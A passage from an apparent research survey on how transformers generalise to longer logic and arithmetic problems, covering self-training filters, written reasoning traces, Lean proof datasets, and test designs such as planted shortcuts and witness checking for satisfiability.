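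Training broke down on harder tasks because each round's mistakes became the next round's training data. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche and counter it with two filters that don't need known correct answers. The first discards answers much shorter than the others in the batch, since wrong answers often leave out digits or steps. The second trains several models from different random starts and keeps only the answers on which most of them agree. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers with written steps, single models were right 31% of the time, but answers on which at least four of five models agreed were right 93.3% of the time. With both filters, multiplication extended from five digits to nine.

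Maze experiments tested reasoning depth and maze size separately. On mazes with 30 nodes, models trained on paths of up to 9 links extended to 30 links when the filter required three models to agree. With the path length fixed at 9 links, they extended to larger mazes in the same way. Without a filter, performance deteriorated in both tests. Starting from pretrained weights also helped. On addition, a Llama model with 3 billion weights extended further per round than one with 1 billion, and both improved faster than the small model.

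This method would be harder to use for a classifier that answers only "sat" or "unsat". Every answer is one word, so answers can't be filtered by length. Agreement between models is a weaker signal with two possible answers than with long numbers, because models that share a bias towards "satisfiable" will agree on the same mistakes. A program could check a satisfying assignment if the model wrote one out, but an "unsat" answer has no equally short evidence to check. The labels in the first round may also be too inaccurate. Richardson and Sabharwal's best T5 scored 80.7% at 20 variables, and in the addition experiments labels of that quality mostly led to worse accuracy in the next round. Moving from 12 variables to 13 instead of 20 would give better labels. Lee and colleagues report that the method also fails when a model cannot generalise at all beyond its training lengths, as with multiplication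 without written steps.

### Testing on a third range

Suppose a classifier trained on problems with 5 to 12 variables fails at 30, and adding 200 problems with 30 variables to its training set makes it accurate there. It may have already learned a sound procedure but been unable to apply it at unfamiliar positions until the long problems trained them. Or it may have learned a separate way of answering 30-variable problems, perhaps just a new cutoff for a count of some surface feature. Testing at 30 variables cannot distinguish these explanations, because accuracy there would be the same under both.

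Testing on a third range, left out of both the original training set and the added problems, can distinguish a repaired procedure from a memorised range. In this example, the third range would include problems with 50 variables and some with 20, which fall between the two trained ranges. A classifier with a repaired procedure should do well at both sizes, allowing for the harder computation at 50. One that has memorised a new range should do well near 30 and worse on either side, as Jelassi and colleagues' models did at the odd lengths. In *Extrapolation by Association*, addition generalised to the 32 digits covered by its auxiliary task but stayed poor beyond them, which is evidence against full recovery. Lee and colleagues did find real extension on addition and copying. Each round's model was accurate at several lengths that neither the correct examples nor its own answers had covered.

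Failure in the third range is ambiguous unless the experimenter also controls for position. A 50-variable problem is much longer than a 30-variable one, so a classifier might fail at 50 only because the later positions are new again. Two of the methods above rule this out. Veitsman and colleagues' random shifts train every position in advance, and padding extends short problems to the full length. For satisfiability, the padding could be sentences from an unrelated, satisfiable problem, as in the numerical study by Madusanka, Valentino and colleagues.

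Padding is also a good control for the added examples. One copy of the classifier gets 200 real problems with 30 variables, and another gets 200 problems with 12 variables padded to the same number of tokens. If both copies recover equally, the long problems helped by giving practice with positions. If only the first recovers, the long problems taught it something about larger problems, and testing on the third range would show whether that carries over beyond 30 variables. Each copy needs several random starts, because transfer between related tasks varied so much from one start to another.

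The third range should also lie well beyond the second. Models often solve problems slightly longer than those they were trained on, so success at 32 variables after training at 30 would prove little. Even success at 50 would not prove that the procedure works at every size. On satisfiability, the score to beat is 51.8%, which Richardson and Sabharwal's mixed-size T5 reached at 50 variables with no larger problems added to its training set.

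## When writing out the steps helps and when it hurts

T5 and its relatives had to label a satisfiability problem without writing out any steps. Current reasoning models instead write a reasoning trace before they answer. An early result suggested that writing out the steps could make length generalisation worse. Sinha, Pal and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Symbolic Reasoning with Transformers*, trained transformers on questions about relationships between entities, stated in ordinary English. Some models learned to write a proof in English before the answer, and others to give only the answer. On questions that needed longer proofs than those in training, the models that wrote no proof did better.

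Forward-chaining proofs, which start from the facts, were easier for models to write, but models generalised better with backward-chaining proofs, which start from the question and work back. Training on longer, more exhaustive proofs also improved generalisation. Sinha and colleagues take the success of the answer-only models as a sign that transformers have efficient internal ways of reasoning that are hard to interpret. The shortcuts that BERT learned on SimpleLogic suggest another explanation. The answer-only models may have relied on surface cues that still predict the label at greater depth, which would be little help to a model that has to get a whole proof right.

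### What a trace adds and what it costs

A transformer with 12 layers applies 12 rounds of attention before producing a token. If that token is part of a trace, the model reads it on the next pass and applies 12 more rounds, so writing 100 tokens allows up to 1,200 rounds in sequence. The hand-built BERT for SimpleLogic runs out of layers after ten steps of forward chaining, but a network that can do one step and write down the result can chain as many steps as it has room to write.

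Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, review what theorists have proved about the extra power a transformer gains by writing out steps. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, whose circuits of logic gates have a fixed number of layers however long the input is. With a written trace about as long as the input, a transformer can also solve problems that most researchers believe lie outside TC⁰, such as working out where five objects end up after a long list of shuffles. Longer traces make still more problems solvable, though training may not produce the weights needed.

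Traces also bring new ways to fail. If each step is right with probability p and the model never repairs a mistake, a trace of T steps is entirely right with probability pᵀ. At 99% per step, that is 82% after 20 steps and 37% after 100. Training usually makes the problem worse because it uses only correct traces. After its first mistake, the model has to continue from a kind of text that was not in its training data.

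The trace also makes the input longer, so the model has to find the inputs for each new step among more tokens. Anil and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on traces had trouble with this. The model may also loop or wander until it hits a length limit without reaching an answer, which cannot happen with direct prediction.

### Twenty-three million statements

Whether the extra steps are worth these drawbacks depends on the task. To study how, *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) introduces PITA, a dataset of over 23 million statements of propositional logic totalling 95 billion tokens. The model has to decide whether each statement is true under every assignment of truth values. As with entailment, this amounts to checking that the negation is unsatisfiable.

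Each statement comes with a trace in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The trace alternates between tactics, which are commands that transform what remains to be proved, and the proof state Lean returns after each one. A program searches for a proof by trying alternatives in a fixed order, and the trace includes the dead ends, each followed by a command to go back. The trace ends in a success marker if the search finds a proof, or a failure marker if it runs out of alternatives, which means the statement is false.

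Tong and colleagues measure the shape of a task by its depth and breadth. Depth is the number of different proof states in the trace, including those in dead ends. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size, where size counts the variables and the constants "true" and "false". Renaming variables doesn't create a new statement, and neither does reordering or regrouping parts joined by "and" or "or". "p implies q" and "q implies p" therefore count as one statement, while "p implies p" counts as another. The last column of the table gives the number of tokens per statement for each of the dataset's four splits.

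| Split | What the statements look like | Shape | Statements | Tokens per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Any mix of "and", "or" and "implies", up to 5 atoms | Broad, mostly shallow | 3.6 million | about 390 |
| Imply | Only "implies", up to 7 atoms | Broad, mostly shallow | 11 million | about 1,050 |
| Or | "p implies q₁ or q₂ or …", true if p is in the list | Very narrow | 8.7 million | about 9,000 |
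| Pigeonhole | Variants of the pigeonhole principle | Narrow, deepest | 51,000 | about 20,000 |

The pigeonhole principle states that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole holds at least two pigeons. In the variants, each pigeon can use only some of the holes, and the conclusion mentions only some pairs of pigeons. Proofs of these statements can grow exponentially with the number of pigeons and holes. The Or split, by contrast, has very little variety. Ignoring names and order, there are only two Or statements of any given size, one with p in the list and one without.

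Tong and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models from three families, Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, on statements whose proofs were no longer than the split's median, and tested them on statements with longer proofs. Direct-prediction models learned to produce the success or failure marker straight after the statement, and trace models learned to write the whole proof first. Each model trained on about 80,000 examples, by which point accuracy had stopped rising. Both kinds were highly accurate on new statements whose proofs were within the training lengths.

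### Where traces win and where they lose

The table shows percentage accuracy on the longer proofs. The results are for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on the first three splits and one with 7 billion on the pigeonhole split. A trace that reached 32,000 tokens without a marker counted as wrong.

| Split | Chance level | Direct prediction | Trace | Traces that never gave a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
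| Full | 55 | 78.6 | 88.3 | 2.3 |
| Imply | 15 | 34.8 | 76.4 | 1.9 |
| Or | 47 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 3.0 |
| Pigeonhole | 58 | 83.4 | 36.6 | 49.4 |

Traces do better than direct prediction on the two broad splits and worse on the two narrow ones. On pigeonhole statements, direct prediction leads by up to 50 points with the 7-billion-parameter model. Gemma and Llama models showed the same pattern.

The chance level here is the accuracy of guessing "true" as often as "true" occurs in the training data. For the Imply split it is only 15%, because 99.0% of the training statements are true and only 14.3% of the test statements are:

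0.990 × 0.143 + 0.010 × 0.857 ≈ 0.15

The imbalance probably comes from the proof search. One successful path proves a statement true, but the search has to exhaust every path to show that a statement is false. False statements therefore tend to have long proofs, and splitting the data by proof length partly splits it by label. In 80,000 Imply examples, a model would see only about 800 false statements.

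The direct-prediction model was still biased towards "true" on the test, where it got 91.0% of the true Imply statements right but only 27.1% of the false ones. When the trace model reached a label, it was right on 60.6% of the true statements and 80.3% of the false ones, so writing out the search seems to have weakened the bias. Always answering "false" would have scored 85.7%, better than either model.

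Balanced accuracy, which gives true and false statements equal weight, is therefore a fairer measure. By this measure, the traces' lead on the Imply split shrinks from 42 points to between 8 and 11. The exact figure is uncertain because the saved results do not record the correct labels of the unfinished traces. On the pigeonhole split, direct prediction is still ahead, scoring 90.5% against at most 59.4% for the trace model.

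Half of the pigeonhole traces never reached a label, and about 72% of the rest reached the right one. Unfinished traces therefore account for most, but not all, of the gap with direct prediction. In one example, a 7-billion-parameter model matched the correct proof for several thousand tokens, then numbered a proof state 100 instead of 59. It diverged from there and was still writing at 32,000 tokens, well past the end of the correct proof. A model has little room for extra steps because pigeonhole examples average 20,000 tokens and the test uses the longer half.

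The trace models, unlike the others, had seen proofs during training, which might have helped them even if they wrote none at test time. To check this, Tong and colleagues continued training copies of the trace models in two ways, using roughly the same number of training tokens. One copy learned to answer at once, and the other kept writing proofs. For the 7-billion-weight model, median accuracy was 82% with traces and 69% without on the Full split, 57% and 30% on the Imply split, and 96.5% and 100% on the Or split. A much smaller model scored 2% with traces and 48% without on the pigeonhole split. There were only four or five runs of each kind, but the results suggest that on the broad splits the benefit comes largely from writing the proof at test time.

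Tong and colleagues attribute the reversal to breadth and depth, but warn that the splits also differ in vocabulary, sentence form and token length. Two details of the narrow splits make this warning more serious. An Or statement has a long Lean proof, but a model can answer it by checking whether p occurs again in the list, which a single round of attention can do at any length. The depth therefore comes from the proof system rather than the question. The pigeonhole split has only 36 conditions, each with its parts bracketed in about 1,400 ways that don't affect whether the statement is true. If some conditions occur both above and below the median proof length, a classifier that recognises a condition from training could answer its longer versions without any pigeonhole reasoning. The success of direct prediction on these splits is therefore weak evidence that it can extend a deep computation.

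### Right answers with wrong proofs

Accuracy on the final label doesn't show whether the trace supports it. Tong and colleagues ran 100 traces per split from 7-billion-parameter models through Lean. A trace counts as correct in the table if Lean accepts every step, Lean's proof states match those the model wrote, and the trace ends in a valid proof of a true statement or the failure marker for a false one.

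| Split | Correct label | Correct label and correct trace | Valid proofs among "true" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 86 | 72 | 19 of 29 |
| Imply | 59 | 23 | 1 of 37 |
| Or | 95 | 86 | 32 of 32 |
| Pigeonhole | 48 | 30 | 0 of 15 |

On the Imply split, fewer than half of the correct labels came with a correct trace. Only one of the 37 "true" answers had a valid proof, and most of the other statements were probably false and so had no valid proof. The models had learned to write convincing Lean, and even on the pigeonhole split, on average 82% of a trace's steps passed before the first mistake.

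All 52 valid proofs in the sample had the correct label, so a valid proof is strong evidence that the answer is correct, but a correct answer is weak evidence that the proof is valid. The test is also easier to pass when the answer is "false", because a model can reach the failure marker through valid steps without having tried every alternative. Lean cannot certify from such a trace that a statement is false. A model can also get the final label right by reading it off a cue in the trace, so some tests deliberately plant shortcuts in traces.

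### A small model of the same reversal

Tong and colleagues reproduced the reversal in a task simple enough to analyse. The task has B separate branches of D symbols each, and every symbol implies all the later ones in its branch. The model sees two symbols and decides whether the first implies the second. In the negative examples, the two symbols come from different branches. Training pairs are at most k places apart, and test pairs are further apart. They trained one-layer transformers from scratch, some to answer immediately and others to first list the remaining symbols in the second symbol's branch.

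As the number of branches B grew, the direct model's accuracy on distant pairs fell roughly in proportion to 1/B², while the trace model's stayed high. The trace model lists the whole branch first, so it then only has to check whether the first symbol appears twice, and this check is the same for near and distant pairs. Since the model has no positional encoding, every test sequence is in effect a reordering of some training sequence.

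Longer branches favoured direct prediction. When the researchers doubled the network's width, direct-prediction models could learn branches twice as long, but trace models could learn branches only about 1.4 times as long. A simplified version of their argument goes as follows:

1. The attention layer averages the vectors of all L symbols in the sequence. Each vector consists of H random numbers.
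2. If all the symbols differ, each number in the average has a variance of 1/L. If one symbol appears twice, the variance is (L + 2)/L², which is larger by a factor of 1 + 2/L.
3. The model has only H numbers from which to judge the variance, so its estimate has a relative error of about √(2/H).
4. The difference disappears in the noise once 2/L is smaller than √(2/H), that is, once L is greater than about √(2H).

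With H = 512, the limit is around 32 symbols. Four times the width only doubles it.

In this analysis, the model receives a correct list and has to produce only the label, so wrong steps and endless traces cannot affect the result. A long trace can still hurt performance even when every step in it is right. Tong and colleagues do not present this effect as the cause of the pigeonhole failures, which came mostly from unfinished traces.

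The PITA models also learned from fixed, correct proofs. Current reasoning models mostly learn to write their own traces through reinforcement learning, so they may manage long traces better than a model trained only to imitate Lean proofs. GPT-5 solved most of Altabaa and colleagues' tasks at lengths where direct prediction failed.

### Trained on five steps, tested on 160

A trace extends to longer problems more easily if each step needs only a few inputs and the model can reliably find them. Huang and colleagues studied this in LEGO, a task that tracks a changing value along a chain of variables. A problem might state that a = 1, b = −a and c = +b. The model writes the value of each variable in turn, first b = −1 and then c = −1. For each step it needs the clause that defines the next variable and the value it has just written.

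The experiments used two versions of the task. In the cyclic version, six values are arranged in a circle, and each action moves a fixed number of places round it. In the permutation version, there are five values, and an action can be any of the 120 ways of rearranging them. Huang and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with two attention heads and no positional encoding on chains of five actions. In testing, the model had to write every value itself, and a chain counted as solved only if all the values were right.

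The model was nearly perfect up to 160 actions on the cyclic version, but on the permutation version it generalised only to a modest multiple of the training length. Both models had learned to find the next clause by its variable name, even when the clauses came in random order. When the chain grew from 10 to 20 actions, attention to the right action clause stayed steady in the cyclic version but faded at later steps in the permutation version. Attention to the latest value showed the reverse pattern, so Huang and colleagues conjecture that how far a model generalises depends on continued attention to the action clause.

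They explain the fading by the way training corrects some attention mistakes and not others. If the model attends to the wrong clause but that clause's action happens to produce the right next value, the answer is still right, so training does not correct the attention. This is common because 24 of the 120 permutations turn any given value into any other given value. But in these experiments, a random wrong clause produces the right next value about one time in five in the permutation version and one time in six in the cyclic version, and that gap seems too small to explain the difference between them. Another part of their analysis may matter more. In the permutation version, the network gives very unequal weight to the action and the current value, which makes it harder to keep attention balanced between the two clauses.

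Self-training removed the limit. The model trained on 5 actions labelled problems with 10, trained on its own labels, and repeated the process at 20 and 40. After three rounds it matched the cyclic version up to 160 actions. This model could double the problem length each round, whereas Lee and colleagues usually lengthened addition problems by one digit per round. Huang and colleagues prove for a simplified one-layer network that each round yields a model that can solve problems twice as long, so reaching a thousand steps would take about ten rounds. The proof requires a different name for every variable in the chain, so the vocabulary must be at least as large as the longest problem.

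### What traces cannot extend by themselves

The need for fresh names is general. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* that a transformer with a fixed vocabulary and standard positional encodings can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its trace must itself be guaranteed to extend to greater lengths. TC⁰ is also the class that bounds direct prediction, and the proof uses the same idealised learner as the C-RASP guarantees. Traces let a transformer with suitable weights solve more problems, but training on short traces cannot be relied on to produce this ability at every length. The theorem does not determine how soon a particular model will fail.

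Kraus and colleagues attribute the barrier to copying long strings with repeated pieces and finding the latest of several entries about the same thing, two operations that counting programs also fail at.

Kraus and colleagues propose a change to the trace format for each of these operations. Signposts give every position in the problem its own tag, so the model can look up "cell 17" directly. A value-change log records the old and new values only when the value changes. If the log for x contains 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1, then x became 1 twice and stopped being 1 once, so it must now be 1. The model can therefore find the current value by counting, as it could for the coloured balls in well-formed plans. They prove in C*-RASP that traces with both changes and an unlimited supply of tags can carry out any computation. The length of the trace grows in proportion to the number of steps and the length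 of the input.

The format of the steps can matter even without extra names. The usual trace for parity updates a running answer bit by bit, and the model has to keep track of its position in the input. Kraus and colleagues instead have the model write "even, odd, even, odd" until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. For 1101, it writes four words, and the last word, "odd", is the answer. The model only has to compare the number of words with the number of 1s.

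They tested these formats on transformers with 25 million weights, trained from scratch on problems up to length 30. On parity, the new trace stayed accurate up to length 60, where the ordinary trace failed. Signposts clearly helped the models evaluate formulas made of "true", "false" and connectives. With signposts, the models could track five objects through a series of permutations up to about 1.7 times the training length, and they did better still with value changes added. These figures are near best-case, because the researchers reported the three best training runs for each format, chosen using problems that included longer ones.

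The formats also helped pretrained models without any fine-tuning. Three open models with 7 to 70 billion weights generally did better on formulas and permutations when the worked examples used numbers as signposts, and the gain grew with length. In a separate test, the models had to give the final value of a variable in a short program without writing a trace. They did much better when comments in the program recorded each change, such as "1 -> 0". Some of the benefit of a trace can therefore come from how the problem is written.

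### Copying the whole state

Earlier, Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, avoided the search for the latest entry differently, by having the model rewrite the entire state at every step so that the current version is always the last line. The idea comes from the Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each line of the trace copies the previous tape with a few edits. For 4324 + 139, the line after the problem is 432e+13j(1,3). The letters e and j stand for the digits 4 and 9 that the model is adding, and the brackets hold the carry, 1, and the result digit, 3.

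The method needs reliable copying, which depends on the positional encoding. Hou and colleagues used an encoding in which a few attention heads attend only to the last few tokens, while the others attend to all tokens without positional information. They trained transformers with 150 million weights from scratch on numbers of up to 50 digits. At 100 digits, accuracy was 98% for addition and 97% for multiplication by a one-digit or three-digit number. On a simple training algorithm for linear regression, the same approach generalised from 50 data points to 80 with 95% accuracy, counting small rounding errors as correct. A model that had to output the regression result directly did much worse.

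Copying the state at every step makes traces long. When a model adds two n-digit numbers, the remaining parts of those numbers shrink as the result grows, and the trace comes to roughly 1.5 × n² digits, which is nearly 4,000 for 50-digit numbers and 15,000 for 100-digit ones. The model can still handle these traces because it needs only the latest line at each step. Hou and colleagues limited its attention to the 500 most recent tokens, so it never had to attend to the whole trace.

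One experiment tested whether the method works for any algorithm by training a model on each of ten randomly generated Turing machines, with tapes of up to 50 symbols. The models predicted the next step almost perfectly on tapes two to three times as long. Each test covered only a single step, so the experiment could not measure how errors build up over a whole computation.

The copying mechanism could also work poorly on logic problems. In the theoretical construction, the model finds its place by searching for the last few tokens it wrote, which works only if no short sequence appears twice. In a satisfiability problem with 10 food nouns and 43 clauses, phrases such as "carrot and not steak" will often occur in several sentences, and the model could continue from the wrong one. Kraus and colleagues raise this objection to Turing Programs in general as part of their case for signposts.

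### Throwing the trace away

A model that needs only its current state can discard the rest of the trace. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, study a method in which the model writes a segment of reasoning, ends it with a summary, and continues from the summary alone. The total number of steps can then be very large, though the model never reads more than one segment. They prove that segment length has to grow only with the memory the computation needs, not with its running time.

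They tested this on Sudoku by training small transformers to imitate a solver that fills in cells, detects contradictions and backtracks. Each segment contained 512 tokens plus summaries of the solver's state. A six-layer model with summaries learned the procedure well, but models of the same size trained on ordinary traces failed on puzzles that needed much longer traces than those in training. When the training traces had up to 16,384 tokens, an ordinary trace model did badly even on puzzles well within that range. Adding two layers fixed this last problem, but higher numerical precision made almost no difference.

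The researchers then trained a larger, 12-layer model with summaries on puzzles that needed at most 4,096 tokens of reasoning. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 random test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles, which each needed between 1 and 9 million tokens, at least 240 times the training maximum. If a single uncorrected mistake spoils a solution, the model made fewer than about one such mistake per 10 million tokens. Compounding errors therefore need not ruin long solutions, provided each step looks like the steps in training.

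Hard and easy Sudokus have the same 81 cells and the same rules, so the solver's state takes about the same space and only the reasoning depth grows. In satisfiability, the summary would have to record the truth values chosen so far, whose number grows with the number of variables. The model would also have to keep the clauses in its input, because they differ between problems and it cannot store them in its weights as it can the rules of Sudoku. Summaries would stop the search from lengthening the input, but a model trained on 10 variables and tested on 50 would still have to find clauses in a problem text about five times as long.

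## Test designs that separate a learned procedure from surface patterns

Large problems differ from small ones in several ways. To narrow down the cause of a drop in accuracy, researchers can change one property of the test problems and hold the rest fixed. In their study of numerical satisfiability, Madusanka and colleagues varied problem size, irrelevant text, vocabulary and the range of the numbers one at a time.

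### Labels from inequalities

Their problems use eight sentence patterns. Each has the form "At least K doctors are artists" or "At most K doctors are artists", and either noun can be negated. To label a problem, a program turns it into arithmetic:

1. With n nouns, there are 2ⁿ types of person, according to which nouns apply to them. Doctor, artist and engineer give eight types.
2. The unknowns are the numbers of people of each type. Each sentence sets a limit on the sum of some of these numbers.
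3. One more inequality requires at least one person to exist.
4. The solver Z3 looks for whole numbers that meet all the limits. The problem is satisfiable exactly when such numbers exist.

For the example with 25 doctors and 35 non-doctors, let w with the letters D, A and E stand for the number of people who are doctors, artists and engineers and nothing else on the list. Three of the sentences become:

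- w(DAE) + w(DA) ≤ 25
- w(AE) + w(A) ≤ 35
- w(DAE) + w(AE) ≥ 100

Both terms of the third line also appear in the first two, which add up to at most 60, so there is no solution.

The training set has 130,000 problems, each with 5 to 12 nouns drawn from a list of 155 professions. Madusanka and colleagues used between 2.54 and 3.71 sentences per noun, or 13 to 45 sentences per problem, to stay in the phase-change region. They fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter T5 model further trained to follow instructions, and Gemma-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google.

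The table gives accuracy in per cent. It also gives Flan-T5-XL's F1 score, which is 2h / (2h + e), where h is the number of satisfiable problems the model recognised and e is its total number of errors. A model that never answers "satisfiable" has an F1 of 0 even if its accuracy is 50%.

| Test problems | Flan-T5-XL | Its F1 | Gemma-2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same procedure as in training | 89.4 | 89.7 | 84.4 |
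| 13 to 16 nouns | 78.4 | 78.1 | 73.4 |
| Irrelevant sentences added, up to 45 in all | 73.4 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences added, more than 45 | 70.8 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| Professions absent from training | 86.5 | 86.8 | 79.6 |
| Symbols such as P_1 instead of nouns | 73.9 | 67.9 | 50.6 |
| Numbers from 100 to 500 | 85.3 | 85.8 | 79.1 |
| Numbers from 1,000 to 5,000 | 83.5 | 83.8 | 76.2 |
| Numbers from 100 to 5,000 | 78.6 | 79.8 | 68.1 |

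Smaller versions of Flan-T5 started from much lower accuracy (72.2% with 770 million weights and 58.4% with 220 million) but lost accuracy in a similar pattern. The study gives one figure per model and test, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

### Size and irrelevant sentences

On problems with 13 to 16 nouns, Flan-T5-XL loses 11 points. The test set has only 800 problems because a problem with 16 nouns has 65,536 unknowns and takes a long time to solve. The margin of error is therefore about three points either way, much less than the drop. However, the test changes length as well as size. Estimated from word counts at about six words per sentence, the problems have 33 to 60 sentences, so the average one is about as long as the longest in training.

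Adding irrelevant sentences to test problems separates a learned procedure from surface patterns, because a sound procedure would not be affected. Madusanka and colleagues took ordinary test problems and added sentences from a second, satisfiable problem about other professions. In about half the cases, the combined text still had no more than 45 sentences, the training maximum. Accuracy on these fell to 73.4%, and excess length cannot explain that drop. They suggest that the models struggle because the text contains two separate problems, which never happened in training.

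One weakness of this design is that it controls the number of sentences but not the number of nouns. The texts within the training length average about 39 sentences, or 12 or 13 nouns at the study's ratios, so many of them have more nouns than any training problem. Pairing only small problems that together have at most 12 nouns would fix this.

Second, the added sentences can change the answer. Suppose the original problem allows at most 10 doctors who are artists, 10 doctors who are not, 10 non-doctors who are artists and 10 non-doctors who are not, so the population is at most 40. Adding "At least 50 bakers are singers" makes the text unsatisfiable, although the original problem and the added sentence are each satisfiable and share no nouns. Madusanka and colleagues always kept the original label, so some labels may be wrong.

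If half the problems within the training length are satisfiable, the F1 scores imply that Flan-T5-XL recognised about 58% of the satisfiable ones and 88% of the unsatisfiable ones. Some of its apparent errors could be correct answers to mislabelled problems, but wrong labels could account for the whole drop only if they affected about 40% of the satisfiable problems. A program could check the labels by comparing the population sizes that the two parts allow.

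Irrelevant text is a safer test in ordinary propositional logic, because satisfiable sentences about other variables can never change the answer. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* also uses a better control, comparing 75 relevant clauses plus 25 irrelevant ones with two other problems, one containing only the 75 relevant clauses and one containing 100 relevant clauses. The first comparison measures the effect of the irrelevant text, and the second measures the effect of having more relevant clauses at the same length. The irrelevant clauses significantly reduced accuracy in three of the four problem families. In one of those families, though, a problem with irrelevant clauses could be easier than an equally long problem without them, so length alone was a poor guide to difficulty. The study tested reasoning models that wrote out their steps, and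 a classifier might behave differently.

### New names and new numbers

Flan-T5-XL loses only three points when the nouns are replaced with professions that were absent from training, but more than 15 when they are replaced with symbols such as P_1. Gemma-2b answers "unsatisfiable" to almost every problem with symbols, so its accuracy falls to 50.6%, roughly the share of unsatisfiable problems in the test set, with an F1 of 2.85. Renaming changes neither the logic nor the number of sentences, so neither can explain these drops. The test cannot rule out that the models learned a sound procedure that works only on words they recognise as names for groups of people. Fine-tuning on a mixture of nouns and symbols would help to test this possibility.

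In the number tests, Madusanka and colleagues suspect that the models compare first digits, a method that works when all the numbers have the same number of digits but ranks 900 above 1,000. Flan-T5-XL loses only six points on problems with numbers from 1,000 to 5,000, but 11 when the numbers run from 100 to 5,000. Problems in the narrower range are much like training problems with longer numerals, because multiplying all the numbers in a problem by 100 almost never changes the answer. Any solution can be multiplied by 100 too.

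That test also widens the spread of the numbers, which changes the kind of problem the sampler produces. In training, the largest number is at most five times the smallest, but in the test it can be 50 times the smallest. A range from 800 to 4,000 would mix three-digit and four-digit numbers and keep the fivefold spread. If accuracy still dropped on that range, the first-digit explanation would be much stronger.

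### Planted shortcuts

Tests like these can show that a model depends on something irrelevant, but they often don't show what. One way to find out is to plant a known cue in the training data and break it at test time. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, did this with small transformers trained from scratch to evaluate arithmetic expressions by writing out a trace, with all results reduced to their last digit. (This is a different Yang from the one who studied the limits of C-RASP.)

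In one of their six constructions, the expression squares the value z of a long sub-expression twice and then adds a number Y. The training data always use

Y = (z − z⁴) mod 10,

which makes the final answer equal to z. If z is 3, then z⁴ is 81, which counts as 1, so Y is 2 and the answer is 3. The value z already appears in the trace, so a model can copy it and skip the last steps. At test time Y is random. With z = 3 and Y = 7 the right answer is 8, and a model that copies will write 3. Yang and colleagues therefore report a shortcut rate, the share of test answers that match the planted cue, alongside accuracy.

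They also trained a recursive model, which solves each sub-expression in a separate context and passes back only the result, so it has no access to the cue. Each percentage in the table is based on 300 test expressions.

| Planted cue | Accuracy, cue intact | Accuracy, cue broken | Shortcut rate | Recursive model, cue broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier value in the trace | 100.0 | 7.0 | 92.7 | 87.3 |
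| A number hidden in an inner step | 99.7 | 0.3 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Sum of the first three inner results | 100.0 | 10.3 | 88.0 | 95.7 |
| Sum of the last three inner results | 100.0 | 1.0 | 79.7 | 99.7 |
| Sum of the positions of inner zeros | 100.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 | 97.0 |
| Odd or even position of the answer | 100.0 | 9.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |

The shortcut rates show that the models' wrong answers mostly follow the cue, whereas low accuracy alone could have many explanations. The recursive model is a control, and its high accuracy shows that the training data contained enough information to learn the intended computation.

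The control is valid only if the recursive model has no other access to the cue. Squaring twice ensures this, because z⁴ always ends in 0, 1, 5 or 6 and so cannot reveal z. When Yang and colleagues tried a version in which the visible value revealed z, the recursive model learned the shortcut too, and they dropped it.

In these experiments the cue was right on every training example, so the result shows which rule a model prefers when the data allow both, not whether models trained on ordinary logic data use such cues. Training data with some counterexamples is more realistic. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) varies the share of training examples that agree with the cue, then tests on two sets of 2,048 problems, one where the cue is always right and one where it is always wrong. The paper repeats its main experiments with 30 random starts.

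A similar design could test the effect of size directly. Suppose that satisfiable training problems with 5 to 12 variables usually begin with a sentence about carrots and unsatisfiable ones usually don't. An experimenter could then break this link in test problems with 12 variables and with 30. A higher shortcut rate at 30 would mean that larger problems make the model rely more on the cue.

### Checking the witness as well as the label

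A yes-or-no answer can be right by luck or bias. When a problem is satisfiable, a model can also give a witness, an assignment of truth values that satisfies every clause, which a program can check almost instantly. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* asks for both the yes-or-no answer and, for satisfiable problems, a witness on 2-SAT.

The table covers two of its families, in which every problem is satisfiable. In the first, each ordinary variable must equal one of a few free variables or its negation. In the second, one group of clauses is satisfied when all variables are true, another when all are false, and a single clause connects the groups. Each figure is a percentage of 60 prompts (10 formulas, each in six wordings).

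| Family and number of clauses | GPT-OSS-120B, label | Valid witness | Llama 3.3 70B, label | Valid witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked variables, 10 | 100.0 | 83.3 | 100.0 | 1.7 |
| Linked variables, 50 | 100.0 | 8.3 | 93.3 | 0.0 |
| Two connected groups, 10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 55.0 |
| Two connected groups, 100 | 100.0 | 53.3 | 100.0 | 1.7 |
| Two connected groups, 200 | 73.3 | 23.3 | 98.3 | 0.0 |

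Llama's label accuracy is nearly perfect at every size and higher than GPT-OSS's at 200 clauses, but this is because Llama is biased towards answering "satisfiable". *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) found the same bias in Llama 3 70B, which was right on 52.6% of the hardest satisfiable problems and labelled 80.0% of the unsatisfiable ones satisfiable.

*MathConstraint* (2026) tests twelve models on combinatorial problems and calls the difference between the two scores a witness gap. Some models answered "satisfiable" but gave an invalid witness, and others failed to find a witness and concluded that none existed.

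A model can produce an invalid witness without guessing. The 50-clause problems with linked variables have 25 variables whose values must match another variable's. A model that got each one right 95% of the time would produce a fully valid assignment only 28% of the time. The share of clauses satisfied would help distinguish a near miss from a guess.

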